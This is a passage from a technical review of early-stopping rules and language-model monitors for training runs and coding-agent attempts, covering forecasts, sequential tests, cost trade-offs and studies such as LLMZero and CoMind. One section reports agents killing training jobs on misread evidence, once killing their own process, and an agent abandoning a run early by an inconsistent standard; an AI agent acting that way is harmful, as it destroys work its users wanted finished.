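3. It computes a threshold, τ = best score so far + α × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of past final scores and α is a tolerance that the user chooses.
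4. If the forecast exceeds τ and a statistical test gives high confidence, the module aborts the run and the agent receives a penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score is 1.00, the spread is 0.02 and α = 2. The threshold is then 1.00 + 2 × 0.02 = 1.04. If the run ends at t = 100 and the fit gives a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 1.00, the forecast is 0.5 × 100^(−0.5) + 1.00 = 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05. This is above the threshold, so the run stops. With c = 0.98, the forecast is 1.03 and the run continues.

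The decision therefore depends on a difference of 0.02 in c, the parameter that is hardest to estimate early. A second curve, with a = 0.507, b = 0.378 and c = 0.95, stays within about 0.004 of the first between t = 4 and t = 25, but forecasts 1.039 at t = 100, just under the threshold. If the loss readings are noisy by 0.005, the data from the first quarter of the run are not enough to tell which curve is right.

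The tolerance doesn't account for this uncertainty. σ measures how much the final scores of past recipes differed, not how wrong a forecast tends to be. A few terrible experiments would increase σ and make the rule lenient, while a long series of near-identical ones would make it strict, even if the forecasts were equally accurate in both cases. It would be better to base the tolerance on the module's forecast errors, measured by comparing what it would have forecast for completed runs at the same point in training with their final scores.

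In an overnight run of about eight hours on one H100 GPU, Jain and colleagues completed 101 experiments. The module aborted 54.3% of experiments, after 37.6% of their time on average. They give a formula for the gain in throughput, where p is the share of runs aborted and μ is the average fraction of the time those runs used:

G = 1 / (1 − p(1 − μ)) = 1 / (1 − 0.543 × 0.624) ≈ 1.51

The paper nevertheless reports a gain of 1.35. Overhead could explain the difference. The average run trained for about 198 seconds, but 101 runs in eight hours is one every 285 seconds. That leaves 87 seconds per run for other work, presumably writing the edit, compiling and updating the agent. Stopping early doesn't save any of this time. Including it gives (300 + 87) / (198 + 87) ≈ 1.36, close to the reported figure.

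The practical gain was even smaller. The full system ran only 15% more experiments than a simpler agent with no reinforcement learning, which completed 88 in the same time. The full system's extra overhead used up much of what the module saved.

The stopping rule is clear and easy to copy, but the results are weak evidence that it works. Jain and colleagues didn't measure false stops, which would have required letting some of the runs marked for stopping finish. They also don't state the α they used, so readers can't tell how strict the rule was. The full system scored better than the simpler agent (2.681 bits per byte against 2.734), but it also differed in the underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-4o) and the reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping. The setup is also puzzling, because the paper describes training small additions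 to Claude's attention layers, which requires model weights that Anthropic has not published.

### Why forecasts go wrong

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* has much better evidence on forecasting itself. Zhao and colleagues collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast against the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last value:

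skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

after averaging the error ratios geometrically over runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means that the forecaster would have done better to repeat the last value. On pretraining losses, the best curve fitter, a neural network called LC-PFN that its makers had trained on artificial curves, reached 0.66. The other methods that needed no training on similar runs, including a power-law fit, reached at most 0.46.

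Forecasts are much worse when they are based on less of the curve. On a smaller set of runs, LC-PFN's skill was 0.48 after 20% of training, 0.18 after 10% and −1.13 after 5%. The module in AutoResearch-RL makes its first fit at 30 seconds, which is 10% of the run. On noisy reinforcement-learning rewards, the best curve fitter in the main comparison reached only 0.13 even with 20% of the curve, so a forecast rule is of little use there.

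Late changes in the learning rate cause one systematic error in loss forecasts. A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly but also keeps them jumping around good values, which holds the loss up. When the recipe lowers the rate towards the end, the jumping subsides and the loss drops. A power law fitted before the drop doesn't account for it, so the forecast is too high. The rule in AutoResearch-RL compares this forecast with completed runs that have already had their drop, which would make a good run look worse than it is.

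The late phase of training can also change how runs rank. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models whose recipes differed partly in ways that took effect only after the first 20% of training, such as the length of the final decay. When they compared pairs of runs, the run that was ahead at 20% finished ahead in 45% of the pairs that differed in the decay and 46% of those that differed in a late code change, which is no better than chance.

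Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found another reason why curves cross. An optimizer such as AdamW in effect averages its updates over a stretch of training, whose length as a fraction of the run is

τ = B / (η·λ·D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and D the total number of training tokens. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in AutoResearch-RL.) At a constant learning rate, a small τ makes the loss fall quickly at first but leaves it at a higher floor, because the optimizer averages away less noise. If an agent changes the batch size and leaves everything else alone, τ changes too, and the curves may cross. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to hold τ fixed, the curves kept their order, and stopping at 25% still identified the best batch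 size.

Their forecast includes the learning-rate schedule. For a fraction s of training completed, the shape of the loss curve is

ℓ(s) = ((1 + ε₁) / (s + ε₁))^m + b·(η(s) + ε₂)^q

where η(s) is the learning rate at that point, ε₁ and ε₂ are small constants, and the other parameters come mostly from fits to small, cheap runs. The first term is a power law, and the second shrinks as the learning rate falls. Dividing by the value at s = 1 makes every curve end at 1. The monitor then looks for the final loss that makes the partial curve match this shape. If the shape is at 1.12 after 30% of training and the large run's loss is 2.80 there, the final loss should be about 2.80 / 1.12 = 2.50. In practice it matches a whole stretch of the curve instead of one point.

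In a weight decay sweep on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this method picked a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training. On a model with 3.3 billion parameters, it needed only 10%. Picking whichever setting was ahead at the time worked at first on the larger model but failed on the smaller one. The method requires small runs with matching settings, which an agent that has just changed the architecture may not have.

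A forecast can also err in the other direction, by predicting too low a loss for a slow run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fitted a power law to the first 120 billion tokens of runs at four learning rates, then predicted the loss at about 200 billion. Three forecasts were close. The fourth run had a learning rate far too small for the model, and its loss was still falling with no sign of flattening. The fitted curve kept falling steeply, so the forecast was too optimistic even though it used 60% of the run. A stopping rule based on forecasts might have kept this run, while a rule that compares current losses can make the opposite mistake and stop a slow run that would have ended well.

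A monitor that relies on recent readings and checks during a loss spike may stop a run that would have recovered within a few hundred steps. If it fits a curve by least squares, one very high loss can pull the whole curve upwards because the errors are squared. Bergsma and colleagues note that engineers still judge by eye whether a run has recovered. A reference curve can make that judgement more exact and can also reveal slow damage. In one of their runs, with 1.8 billion parameters, the smoothed loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing it with a smaller model's curve showed that the problem had begun near 60%, around a restart on different hardware allocations, and helped them trace it to a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss.

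Some failures give little warning. Zhao and colleagues tested whether monitors could distinguish 100 runs that later failed from 200 healthy ones, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Excluding monitors that read a signal used to label the failures, the best caught 41% of the runs that later failed. A stopping rule will therefore usually detect a failure after it has begun, so it's safer to design for that.

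### When the question is already settled

A run can also become pointless because its result no longer matters. Let d be the decision the experiment should inform, such as whether to adopt a new recipe. Then

S = 1 if every possible remaining result leads to the same d

Suppose an agent will adopt a recipe only if the trained model solves at least 700 of 1,000 test problems. After the 301st wrong answer, the recipe has failed regardless of the remaining answers. Or suppose the agent compares two recipes in five pairs of runs and will choose the one that wins the most pairs. If one recipe wins the first three, the last two pairs can't change the choice, so the harness can cancel those runs even though nothing is wrong with them.

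This rule needs a decision criterion written down before launch. An agent that starts a sweep just to see what happens has no such criterion, so no result can trigger the rule. In its strict form, the rule also rarely triggers, because almost any future loss is possible in principle. A practical version stops when a different decision has become very unlikely, so it again depends on forecasts and has to account for noise.

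### Combining rules and looking repeatedly

Most monitors stop a run when any one of several predicates fires. A combined rule might read:

```
stop if the loss is NaN or infinite
     or the log has been silent for k minutes
     or the budget is spent
     or the remaining results cannot change the decision
     or (the run has passed its minimum length
         and the forecast was worse than the threshold at 3 checks in a row)
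```

The first four conditions can stop a run immediately because they depend on facts that are unlikely to change by the next check. The forecast depends on noisy data, so the rule adds two safeguards. The minimum length prevents it from stopping a run during warmup or when too little of the curve is available. Persistence, which requires the condition to hold for three checks in a row, filters out brief spikes but wastes two more checks of training when the run really is bad.

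Every extra condition adds its own false alarms. If five predicates each stop 1% of good runs, together they may stop up to 5%.

Repeated checks have the same effect within a single predicate. Suppose a test wrongly condemns a good run 5% of the time whenever the monitor applies it. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real checks overlap, because the tenth uses much of the same data as the ninth. If each check tests a running average at a 5% error rate, and the same amount of new data arrives each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%, nearly four times the error rate the user thought they had chosen. Requiring three alarms in a row before stopping helps a lot if the noise is independent from check to check, because the probability of three false alarms in a row is then 0.05³, or one in 8,000. It helps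 much less if one noisy stretch of data affects all three checks.

A stricter threshold can control the total error. For averages of T independent readings between 0 and 1, from n runs, Jamieson and Talwalkar give a bound that covers every check of every run. With an explicit error probability δ, it is

|average − true mean| ≤ √( ln(4nT²/δ) / (2T) )

For one run, 100 readings and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.26. A monitor that checked only once could use a margin of 0.14, but one that can check at any time needs the wider margin. The bound assumes that the readings scatter around a fixed mean. A training loss keeps moving, so Jamieson and Talwalkar don't use such bounds to rule out runs.

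AutoResearch-RL uses a sequential probability ratio test, which also allows for repeated checks. For each new reading, the test divides the probability of that reading if the run is bad by its probability if the run is good, then multiplies these ratios together. If the run is good, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however many times the monitor checks. Jain and colleagues state a similar guarantee that the chance of a false abort is at most β/(1 − β), or 5.3% at their default setting of β = 0.05.

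That guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right. Jain and colleagues assume a roughly Gaussian distribution of improvements, but a forecast that misses the late drop in the loss is wrong in the same direction every time, so each new check would add to the apparent evidence for a wrong decision. Each fit also reuses all the earlier losses, so treating successive forecasts as independent evidence would count the same data repeatedly. The 5.3% follows from the assumed model, and the real rate can be measured only on completed runs.

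All these calculations require the user to fix the threshold, the schedule of checks and the minimum length before the run starts. An agent that picks a patience or tolerance after seeing the curve can nearly always find one that justifies stopping, or one that justifies continuing, and no error rate applies to a rule chosen that way. The same bias appears when an agent stops a comparison as soon as its favoured recipe is ahead, since noise will often put that recipe ahead at some point. Agents don't reliably plan their checks in advance, so the harness should require the stopping rule as part of the launch command and prevent the agent from changing it until the run ends.

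## Can a language model judge whether a run should continue?

Every rule in the previous section compares a number with a preset threshold. A harness can also give a language model the code, the log and the curves, and prompt it to judge whether the run is worth continuing.

### What a model can add to a fixed rule

The same reading can be harmless in one run and a sign of collapse in another. In reinforcement learning, the KL term normally rises as the model moves away from its starting point, and this is little cause for concern if the reward is steady or rising too. If the KL term jumps and the reward then falls, training has probably collapsed. A threshold on the KL term alone would therefore stop healthy runs as well as bad ones. Entropy also has to be read alongside the reward. It usually falls as the model settles on better answers, but when the reward falls with it, the model is losing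 variety without improving.

*LLMZero* describes a system, built by Amazon researchers, that searches for good reinforcement-learning recipes. It trains in stages and lets a language model change the settings between them. In one chemistry run, the KL loss spiked to 16 times its earlier level and the average answer grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, but the validation score didn't improve. The model treated this combination as a sign of drift and proposed a KL penalty five times as large. In the next stage, the validation score rose from 31.0% to 33.2%.

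Other signals can also reveal problems that a monitor would miss if it read only the validation score. In a run on science questions, the validation score rose from 62.0% to 62.2% between two stages, but the score on separate test questions fell from 59.3% to 56.3%. Entropy had dropped to about 0.2, below the healthy range of 0.7 to 0.8.

Ordinary code can check any combination of signals that someone has thought to specify, such as "stop if the KL term has tripled and the reward has fallen for 20 steps". A language model is more useful for combinations that nobody anticipated, and for evidence that isn't a number, such as a warning message or a sampled answer. It can also use the training script to make predictions. If the script lowers the learning rate at step 800, the model can predict a late drop in the loss that a simple curve fit would miss.

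One experiment suggests that giving the model signals beyond the reward helps. On a small version of a music-theory task, the Amazon system reached 61.5% on the test questions. It reached 49.5% when the researchers gave its model only the reward and withheld entropy, the KL term, gradient norms and answer lengths. They withheld these signals from both the part that proposes settings and the part that stops runs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on stopping. The choice of model mattered even more. The 61.5% came from Claude Opus 4.8, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached 55.5% and Haiku 4.5 reached 39.5%. Ordinary training with no search reached 44.0%. With 200 test questions, the gap between Haiku and no search could be chance, but there is no evidence that Haiku helped.

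Models also misread the names of metrics. One common training library logs a "clip fraction", which counts how often the algorithm capped an update, and a "clip ratio", which counts how many answers hit the length limit. *LLMZero* reports that language models routinely confuse the two, so its prompts include written descriptions of 12 metrics. With these descriptions, the researchers found no errors when they checked every observation in the model's diagnoses against the recorded metrics, but they did this only for the best sequence of stages on each task. A correct observation can still lead to a poor decision. On the music task, the model correctly noticed fast early progress and tightened five settings at once to stabilise it, but the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%.

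### CoMind: five questions and a verdict

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, describe a group of agents that enter machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Coding agents write and run a notebook one cell at a time. While a cell runs, a separate model call acts as the execution monitor. It receives:

- the code,
- the goal of the cell, which the coding agent wrote along with instructions for inspecting the output,
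- the elapsed time, the maximum time and the time remaining, and
- the output so far.

The prompt then lists five questions:

1. Is the loss exploding or NaN?
2. Is the loss decreasing normally?
3. Do any error messages indicate failure?
4. Does the output suggest normal progress?
5. Can the run finish in the time that remains?

The monitor answers CONTINUE or STOP and explains why, including an estimate of the time still needed. It is not allowed to suggest bug fixes. The paper gives no reason for this ban, but it makes sense because the monitor sees only one cell and its output, while the coding agent has the history of the whole notebook and will make the repair. A guess from the monitor could lead the coding agent to pursue the wrong cause.

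Not all five questions need a model. Code can answer the first with a single test. The fifth is mostly arithmetic. If 8 of 30 epochs took 40 minutes, all 30 will take 150 minutes, so the run can't finish within two hours. A model may still help by finding the number 30 in the script. For the third, a text search can find the word "error", but a model can often tell whether the program handled the error and carried on. The second and fourth questions depend on what is normal for this code and this goal, which is hard to specify in advance.

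The monitor can recognise a broken run, but its listed inputs don't include a curve from an earlier run, so it has little basis for deciding that a healthy run will lose to the incumbent.

CoMind won a medal in 36% of 75 past competitions, using OpenAI's o4-mini for all its agents. Li and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one component) vary only the agents' access to public notebooks and discussions, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed to that result. Li and colleagues also don't report how many runs the monitor stopped.

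A monitor can end an oversized job early, but the coding agent still has to choose a smaller one. CoMind's weak result on two sequence-to-sequence competitions points to this limit. Each execution could take at most an hour, and the agents often chose fine-tuning jobs that were too large to finish. CoMind beat 41% of human competitors there, compared with 55% for a simpler agent that could look up the same kind of public material.

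### LLMZero: comparing curves with the incumbent

The early stopper in *LLMZero* compares each run with the best completed run. Every 15 minutes, the harness plots the two together and gives the plots and a text summary to Claude Opus 4.5, which answers CONTINUE or STOP with a reason of one or two sentences.

The prompt makes CONTINUE the default. The model may stop a run only after at least ten training steps, and only if the validation score has no realistic chance of beating the best so far. It must consider the score's slope as well as its current value, since a run that is behind may still overtake the best if it is improving faster. Other metrics provide context but can't justify a stop on their own. This protects runs with odd but harmless readings, and means the entropy collapse in the science run would not have been enough to end it.

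The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on four tasks. They compared the system with a free-form agent, built on Claude Code, that planned its own work and checked its jobs every 5 to 30 minutes.

| Task | Subject | Runs stopped early | GPU-hours | API cost | Free-form agent's API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCoTBench | chemistry | 10 of 16 | 10,013 | $14 | $639 |
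| PaperSearchQA | biomedical questions | 10 of 16 | 6,646 | $11 | $635 |
| SSMR-Bench | music theory | 7 of 10 | 4,159 | $8 | $1,146 |
| WildSci | several sciences | 9 of 16 | 7,370 | $15 | $1,125 |
| Total | | 36 of 58 | 28,188 | $48 | $3,545 |

The stopper ended 62.1% of the runs early, and the researchers estimate that this cut GPU use by 40–60%. The PaperSearchQA results show how such an estimate might be reached. The ten stopped runs averaged 166 GPU-hours and the six completed runs averaged 832, for a total of 6,646. Assuming the stopped runs would otherwise have lasted as long as the completed ones, the total would have been about 13,300 GPU-hours, so stopping them early saved 50%.

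The final test scores were 6% to 15% higher than those from grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen settings. On WildSci, for example, the system scored 58.5% and grid search scored 53.0%. The improvement came mainly from training in stages. On SSMR-Bench, the score fell from 82.2% to 72.8% when the researchers allowed only one stage. Without the stopper, the score was 82.8%, or three more correct answers out of 500, but compute efficiency fell to 0.29 of the full system's. Without the plots, the score was 82.4% and efficiency was 0.6 of the full system's, so the plots probably helped the stopper recognise losing runs sooner. Each figure comes from a single search.

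The system's checks cost at most about two cents each. This assumes that all of the $48 went on stopping decisions, and that the system made about 2,600 checks, which is how many would fit in the roughly 660 hours its 58 runs lasted in total.

However, the total cost also includes GPU time. The free-form agent used about 2,500 GPU-hours across the four tasks, less than a tenth of what the Amazon system used, though its test scores were 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points lower. The Amazon system's fixed prompts clearly save tokens, but with GPU time and API fees added together, it would have been cheaper only if a GPU-hour cost less than about 14 cents.

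### Were the stops right?

Saving GPU time doesn't show that a monitor stopped the right runs, because stopping 62% of runs at random would also save GPU time. *LLMZero* lists the result of every run but doesn't report continuing any of the 36 that the monitor stopped, so its rate of false stops is unknown.

The best run on SSMR-Bench was one of the stopped runs. Its validation score peaked at 87.0% at step 180, and the run ended about 20 steps later. The system keeps the best score and the checkpoints, so stopping the run didn't lose that result, although the run might have improved further.

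Two stopped runs on WildSci had exactly tied the best validation score so far, 63.6%. One more correct answer would have put either of them ahead. With 500 validation questions, the standard error of such a score is

√(0.636 × 0.364 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. When two runs answer the same questions, their difference may be less noisy than this suggests, but a gap of a point or less is still weak evidence that one recipe is better. The stopper's prompt doesn't mention this uncertainty. A single STOP also ends the run, and a run that lasts ten hours faces about 40 checks, so the repeated-checking problem from the previous section applies here too.

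On SSMR-Bench, the search without a stopper did only 0.6 percentage points better than the search with one. The gap should have been clearly larger if the stopper had been ending many runs that would have turned out well. But the two searches consisted of different runs, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether any particular stop was right.

The stopper seems to have let some runs continue too long, a mistake that is easier to see than stopping a run that would have won. Four of the 58 runs lasted about 40 hours each, and none beat the best validation score at the time. On PaperSearchQA, two of them peaked at 39.0% and 38.0% when an earlier run had already reached 42.0%. The stopper had about 160 opportunities to end each of these four runs, which together used 6,409 GPU-hours, or 23% of the total. It may have let them continue because its default was CONTINUE, especially if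 their curves were still rising slowly.

To measure false stops, the harness could ignore a random sample of STOP verdicts and let those runs finish. The sample has to be fairly large. If none of n continued runs beats the incumbent, the false-stop rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. Finishing all 36 stopped runs without finding a winner would therefore show only that the rate is probably below 8%. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how the cost of losing a winner compares with the GPU time saved.

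Researchers can test a model's judgment without new training runs by showing it the first part of a completed run's curve, asking whether the run should continue, and comparing the answer with how the run ended. Repeating this over hundreds of curves would measure both false stops and missed ones, and would show whether the model does better than a plateau rule or a curve fit. The curves should come from runs that were not stopped early, such as the sweeps that Zhao and colleagues replayed to test forecasts.

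### Agents that misread the clock

The monitors in *CoMind* and *LLMZero* make a narrow judgment from a prepared set of inputs. An agent that supervises its own job has to collect the evidence itself, which adds another source of error.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build software that analyses videos of fruit flies. Part of the work was to train a model that locates 21 points on a fly's body. In four cases, an agent killed a training job after overstating its running time by a factor of 13 to 42.

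In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 was working in Claude Code:

1. The agent had a model with a mean error of 3.54 pixels. It started a retraining job of 80 epochs in the background and went on to write the rest of the pipeline.
2. A few steps later it read the job's output file, which was empty.
3. It ran `ps aux`, a command that lists running processes. The line for the job showed 4273 in the CPU column, a start time of 04:24, and 458:00 in the TIME column.
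4. It concluded that the job had been running for 458 minutes, or 7.6 hours, which seemed far too long for 80 epochs. The job had started about 11 minutes earlier.
5. It killed the job and launched a new one.

The TIME column adds up the work of all the processor cores. A CPU reading of 4273% means that the job had kept about 42.7 cores busy, so the elapsed time was

458 / 42.73 ≈ 10.7 minutes

The agent could have worked this out from the line it was reading. It also noticed the start time of 04:24 but assumed the current time was "much later" without checking the clock. The same command with a different option, `ps -o etime`, prints the elapsed time directly.

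This mistake lost only 11 minutes of training, but it could do much more damage in a longer job. With 42.7 busy cores, a job would appear to exceed a two-hour limit in less than three minutes. An agent that repeated the mistake after every relaunch would never complete a run. CoMind's monitor doesn't need to calculate elapsed time because the harness supplies it. Newer models may make the mistake less often, but recording the launch time takes almost no effort.

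Horstmann and colleagues also describe an agent that applied different standards to two runs. GPT-5.4, running in the Terminus-2 framework, had planned 25 epochs for a model of the fly's body points. After three epochs it declared that the error had "plateaued" at about 6.6 pixels and stopped the run. It then tried a different design, which had an error of 7.57 pixels after its first epoch. The agent reasoned that such models sometimes need several epochs to settle, and let the run continue. By the third epoch the error was 5.04 pixels, and it later fell to 4.24.

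The stop may have been correct, since the second design overtook the first, but it shows that the agent's patience depended on something other than the curve. A plateau rule with a patience of three checks couldn't have stopped the run after three epochs, because it would have had no earlier reading to compare them with. All three trials with this combination of model and framework failed the task, after about 0.2 hours on average. The other three combinations passed every trial and took between 1.0 and 3.9 hours. Other differences between the agents may explain the failures, but giving up early probably contributed.

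Even a correct decision to stop can go wrong when the agent carries it out. In two of 27 Claude Code trials, the agent tried to kill a job by searching for processes whose command line contained the name of the job's script. The agent's own command line included the full text of the task, which mentioned that script, so the agent also killed its own process.

The agents did better when they could compute an error score. They could do this when locating body points, because they had labelled images. In nine of 11 trials with several versions, they submitted the best version they had produced. For tracking whole flies, they had no labels and had to judge the results themselves, often by looking at images. In six of eight such trials, they submitted something worse than an earlier version. Across every task in which agents viewed images, they misread, misused or dismissed the evidence more often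 than they used it to fix a fault. A monitor that receives a plot should therefore also receive the numbers behind it, although a plot of two curves is much simpler than a video frame full of flies, and plots did seem to help in the Amazon system.

### Which judgements to compute

Code should therefore calculate anything with a definite answer, and the model should interpret the result. Tang and colleagues' system also combines explicit triggers with a model's interpretation. For a typical training job, the work could be divided like this:

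| Question | What code calculates | What the model interprets |
|---|---|---|
| Will the run finish in time? | elapsed time since the recorded launch, time per step, projected finish | whether a slow start is normal, for example because the program is preparing data |
| Is it losing to the incumbent? | the difference in score at the same step, with its standard error | whether the comparison is fair, for example if the learning-rate schedules differ |
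| Has it stopped improving? | a plateau rule whose patience was fixed at launch | whether the recipe has a change still to come |
| Is the model collapsing? | changes in reward, KL, entropy and answer length over the same steps | whether the combination is harmful, using sampled answers as well |
| Has something broken? | NaN values, exit code, age of the newest log line | whether an error message matters |

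The harness can end a run without calling the model if the loss is NaN or the budget has run out, because neither condition needs interpretation. In other cases, the model should name the value its verdict depends on so the harness can check it. For example, if the model decides to stop a job because it has run for 7.6 hours, but the harness launched that job 11 minutes ago, the harness can reject the verdict automatically.

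The harness should also stop the run. It has the job's process number from the launch, so it doesn't have to search by name and risk killing the agent. If it saves a checkpoint first, it can resume the run when the verdict turns out to be wrong.

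## When does stopping early save more than it costs?

For a single run, the answer is one inequality. Let c be the cost of finishing the run, p the probability that it will succeed, and V the value of a success in the same units as c. Finishing costs c and brings p·V on average, while stopping costs nothing more and brings nothing. The harness should therefore stop the run when

c > p·V, or equivalently p < c/V

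The comparison leaves out GPU time already spent, because neither choice recovers it. The remaining cost shrinks as the run goes on, so a run near its end is worth finishing even if its chances are poor. V, the value of a successful run, is hard to estimate, but one workable estimate is the cost of getting another success by launching new runs.

### A batch of 100 runs

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An agent launches 100 runs of 10 GPU-hours each, and 30 of them would turn out good. Without a monitor, each good run costs 1,000 / 30 = 33.3 GPU-hours. Now suppose a monitor checks every run once, at hour 3, and catches 60% of the bad runs, or 42 of 70. Every stop saves 7 GPU-hours, and the result depends on how many good runs it stops too:

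| False stops | Runs stopped | GPU-hours used | Good runs finished | GPU-hours per good run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 10% of good runs | 45 | 685 | 27 | 25.4 |
| 40% | 54 | 622 | 18 | 34.6 |
| 60% | 60 | 580 | 12 | 48.3 |

The monitor in the last row stops good and bad runs at the same rate, so it does no better than choosing at random. It saves 42% of the total GPU time but uses 45% more for each good run that finishes. The share of runs that *LLMZero* stopped early, 62.1%, therefore doesn't show whether stopping them reduced the GPU time per finished good run.

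The break-even point is the false-stop rate r at which a good run costs the same with and without the monitor:

(1,000 − 7 × (42 + 30r)) / (30 × (1 − r)) = 1,000 / 30

which gives r = 294 / 790, or about 37%.

The rule for a single run gives the same result. If a success is worth 33.3 GPU-hours and finishing a run takes another 7, the harness should stop any run whose chance of success is below 7 / 33.3 = 21%. If it wrongly stops 10% of good runs, 3 of the 45 stopped runs (7%) would have succeeded, so stopping saves more GPU-hours than it loses. At 40%, that rises to 12 of 54 (22%), just above the threshold, and stopping loses more than it saves.

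Monitoring has a cost of its own. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a general formula:

new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

where g is the fraction of the running cost that the stops avoid and m is the monitoring cost as a fraction of the full running cost. Stopping pays only if g > m + r. If monitoring the batch cost as much as 50 GPU-hours, m would be 0.05 and the break-even rate would fall from 37% to 31%.

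### What monitors catch and what they cost

The best measurements of this trade-off come from 2026 studies of coding agents that fix bugs. These studies cover stopping an agent's own attempt at a task rather than a training job, so their numbers don't apply directly to training runs.

Liang and colleagues trained small monitors, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on completed attempts at 4,867 programming tasks. They cut each attempt into short windows and labelled every window from a failed attempt "abort". During a new attempt, the monitor reads the three most recent actions and their outputs at step 5 and every three steps after that, and returns a failure score. The harness stops the attempt if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the harness would stop at most 5% of a separate set of successful attempts.

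They compared their main monitor, an ensemble of five models, with large general-purpose models that judged the same windows. The tests used two collections of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the most expensive judge in each setting:

| Tasks and agent | Monitor | Monitoring cost | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
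|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | $0.44 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | $0.44 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | $127.13 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | $0.20 | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $15.36 | 86.8% | 29.0% | +59.3% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | $0.30 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
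| | Claude Opus 5 | $34.59 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

On Verified, Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, with an AUC of 0.747. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Using Opus 5 still raised the cost per solved task by a third, because its stops avoided 16.0% of the running cost but its checks added 44.9%. On Pro, where attempts cost more, its stops saved enough to cover the cost of its checks.

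On Verified, the small monitor stopped only one failure in 20, and its saving would disappear if monitoring cost about four times as much. On the same tasks with Sonnet as the agent, it stopped nothing.

Its 24.2% saving on Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna also meant stopping 40 of the 144 attempts that would have succeeded. This is still an improvement in cost per solved task, which is a fair measure if the user can spend the savings on other tasks of equal value, but not if they needed those 40 tasks solved.

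A monitor can use even less compute. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) aims to save battery on laptops that run agents locally. Its monitor is a set of decision trees that uses numbers the agent's model has already computed, mainly the probabilities of the ten least likely tokens it chose at each step. The monitor decides once, at a fixed step, whether to stop the attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent solved only 18.8% of tasks, making this decision at step 5 cut the energy wasted on failures by up to 18–19% and lost less than 5% of the successes. More aggressive thresholds sometimes increased the waste, because the energy already spent on a wrongly stopped attempt is also wasted. With a much smaller model as the agent, the token probabilities predicted success or failure no better than guessing.

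*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that reads the task and the last eight steps. It was trained on final outcomes and on how many of the required tests the unfinished code already passed. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. With a target of 5% false stops, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four agent models. On the model where it saved 20.4%, an adapted version of AgentStop saved 12.5% and a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. The monitor itself adds less than 1% to the cost, so putting a 20.4% saving and a 5% false-stop rate into the formula gives a cost per solved task about 16% lower.

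### Bad runs and hard tasks

A monitor can look accurate without using any information about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent attempted two tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Its AUC within either task is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

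*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this happens in practice, using 147,002 recorded attempts by four combinations of model and agent software. In the main dataset, reading the first 20,000 tokens of each attempt raised the predictors' AUC across tasks to 0.61, from 0.57 with the task description alone. Between attempts at the same task, the AUC was about 0.50, or chance level, in all four combinations. A neural monitor adapted from Wang and colleagues' design did no better, even though agents had already run a test by that point in 87.5% of attempts in the main dataset. The same-task AUC reached 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the attempts were still running by then.

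A signal this weak is of little use for deciding when to stop a run. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, early stopping solved more tasks on a fixed budget only when the monitor's AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked much better, solving up to 3.5 times as many tasks as attempting them in turn.

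The cause of a failure determines what to do next. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) points out that a retry helps only if the cause was bad luck. If the task is too hard, the agent should stop or ask a person, and if the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. In the paper's data, a score based only on how often other models failed a task reached an AUC of 0.92, while predictors that read the attempt reached about 0.62. An alarm from such a predictor mostly marks hard tasks, which a retry is least likely to solve.

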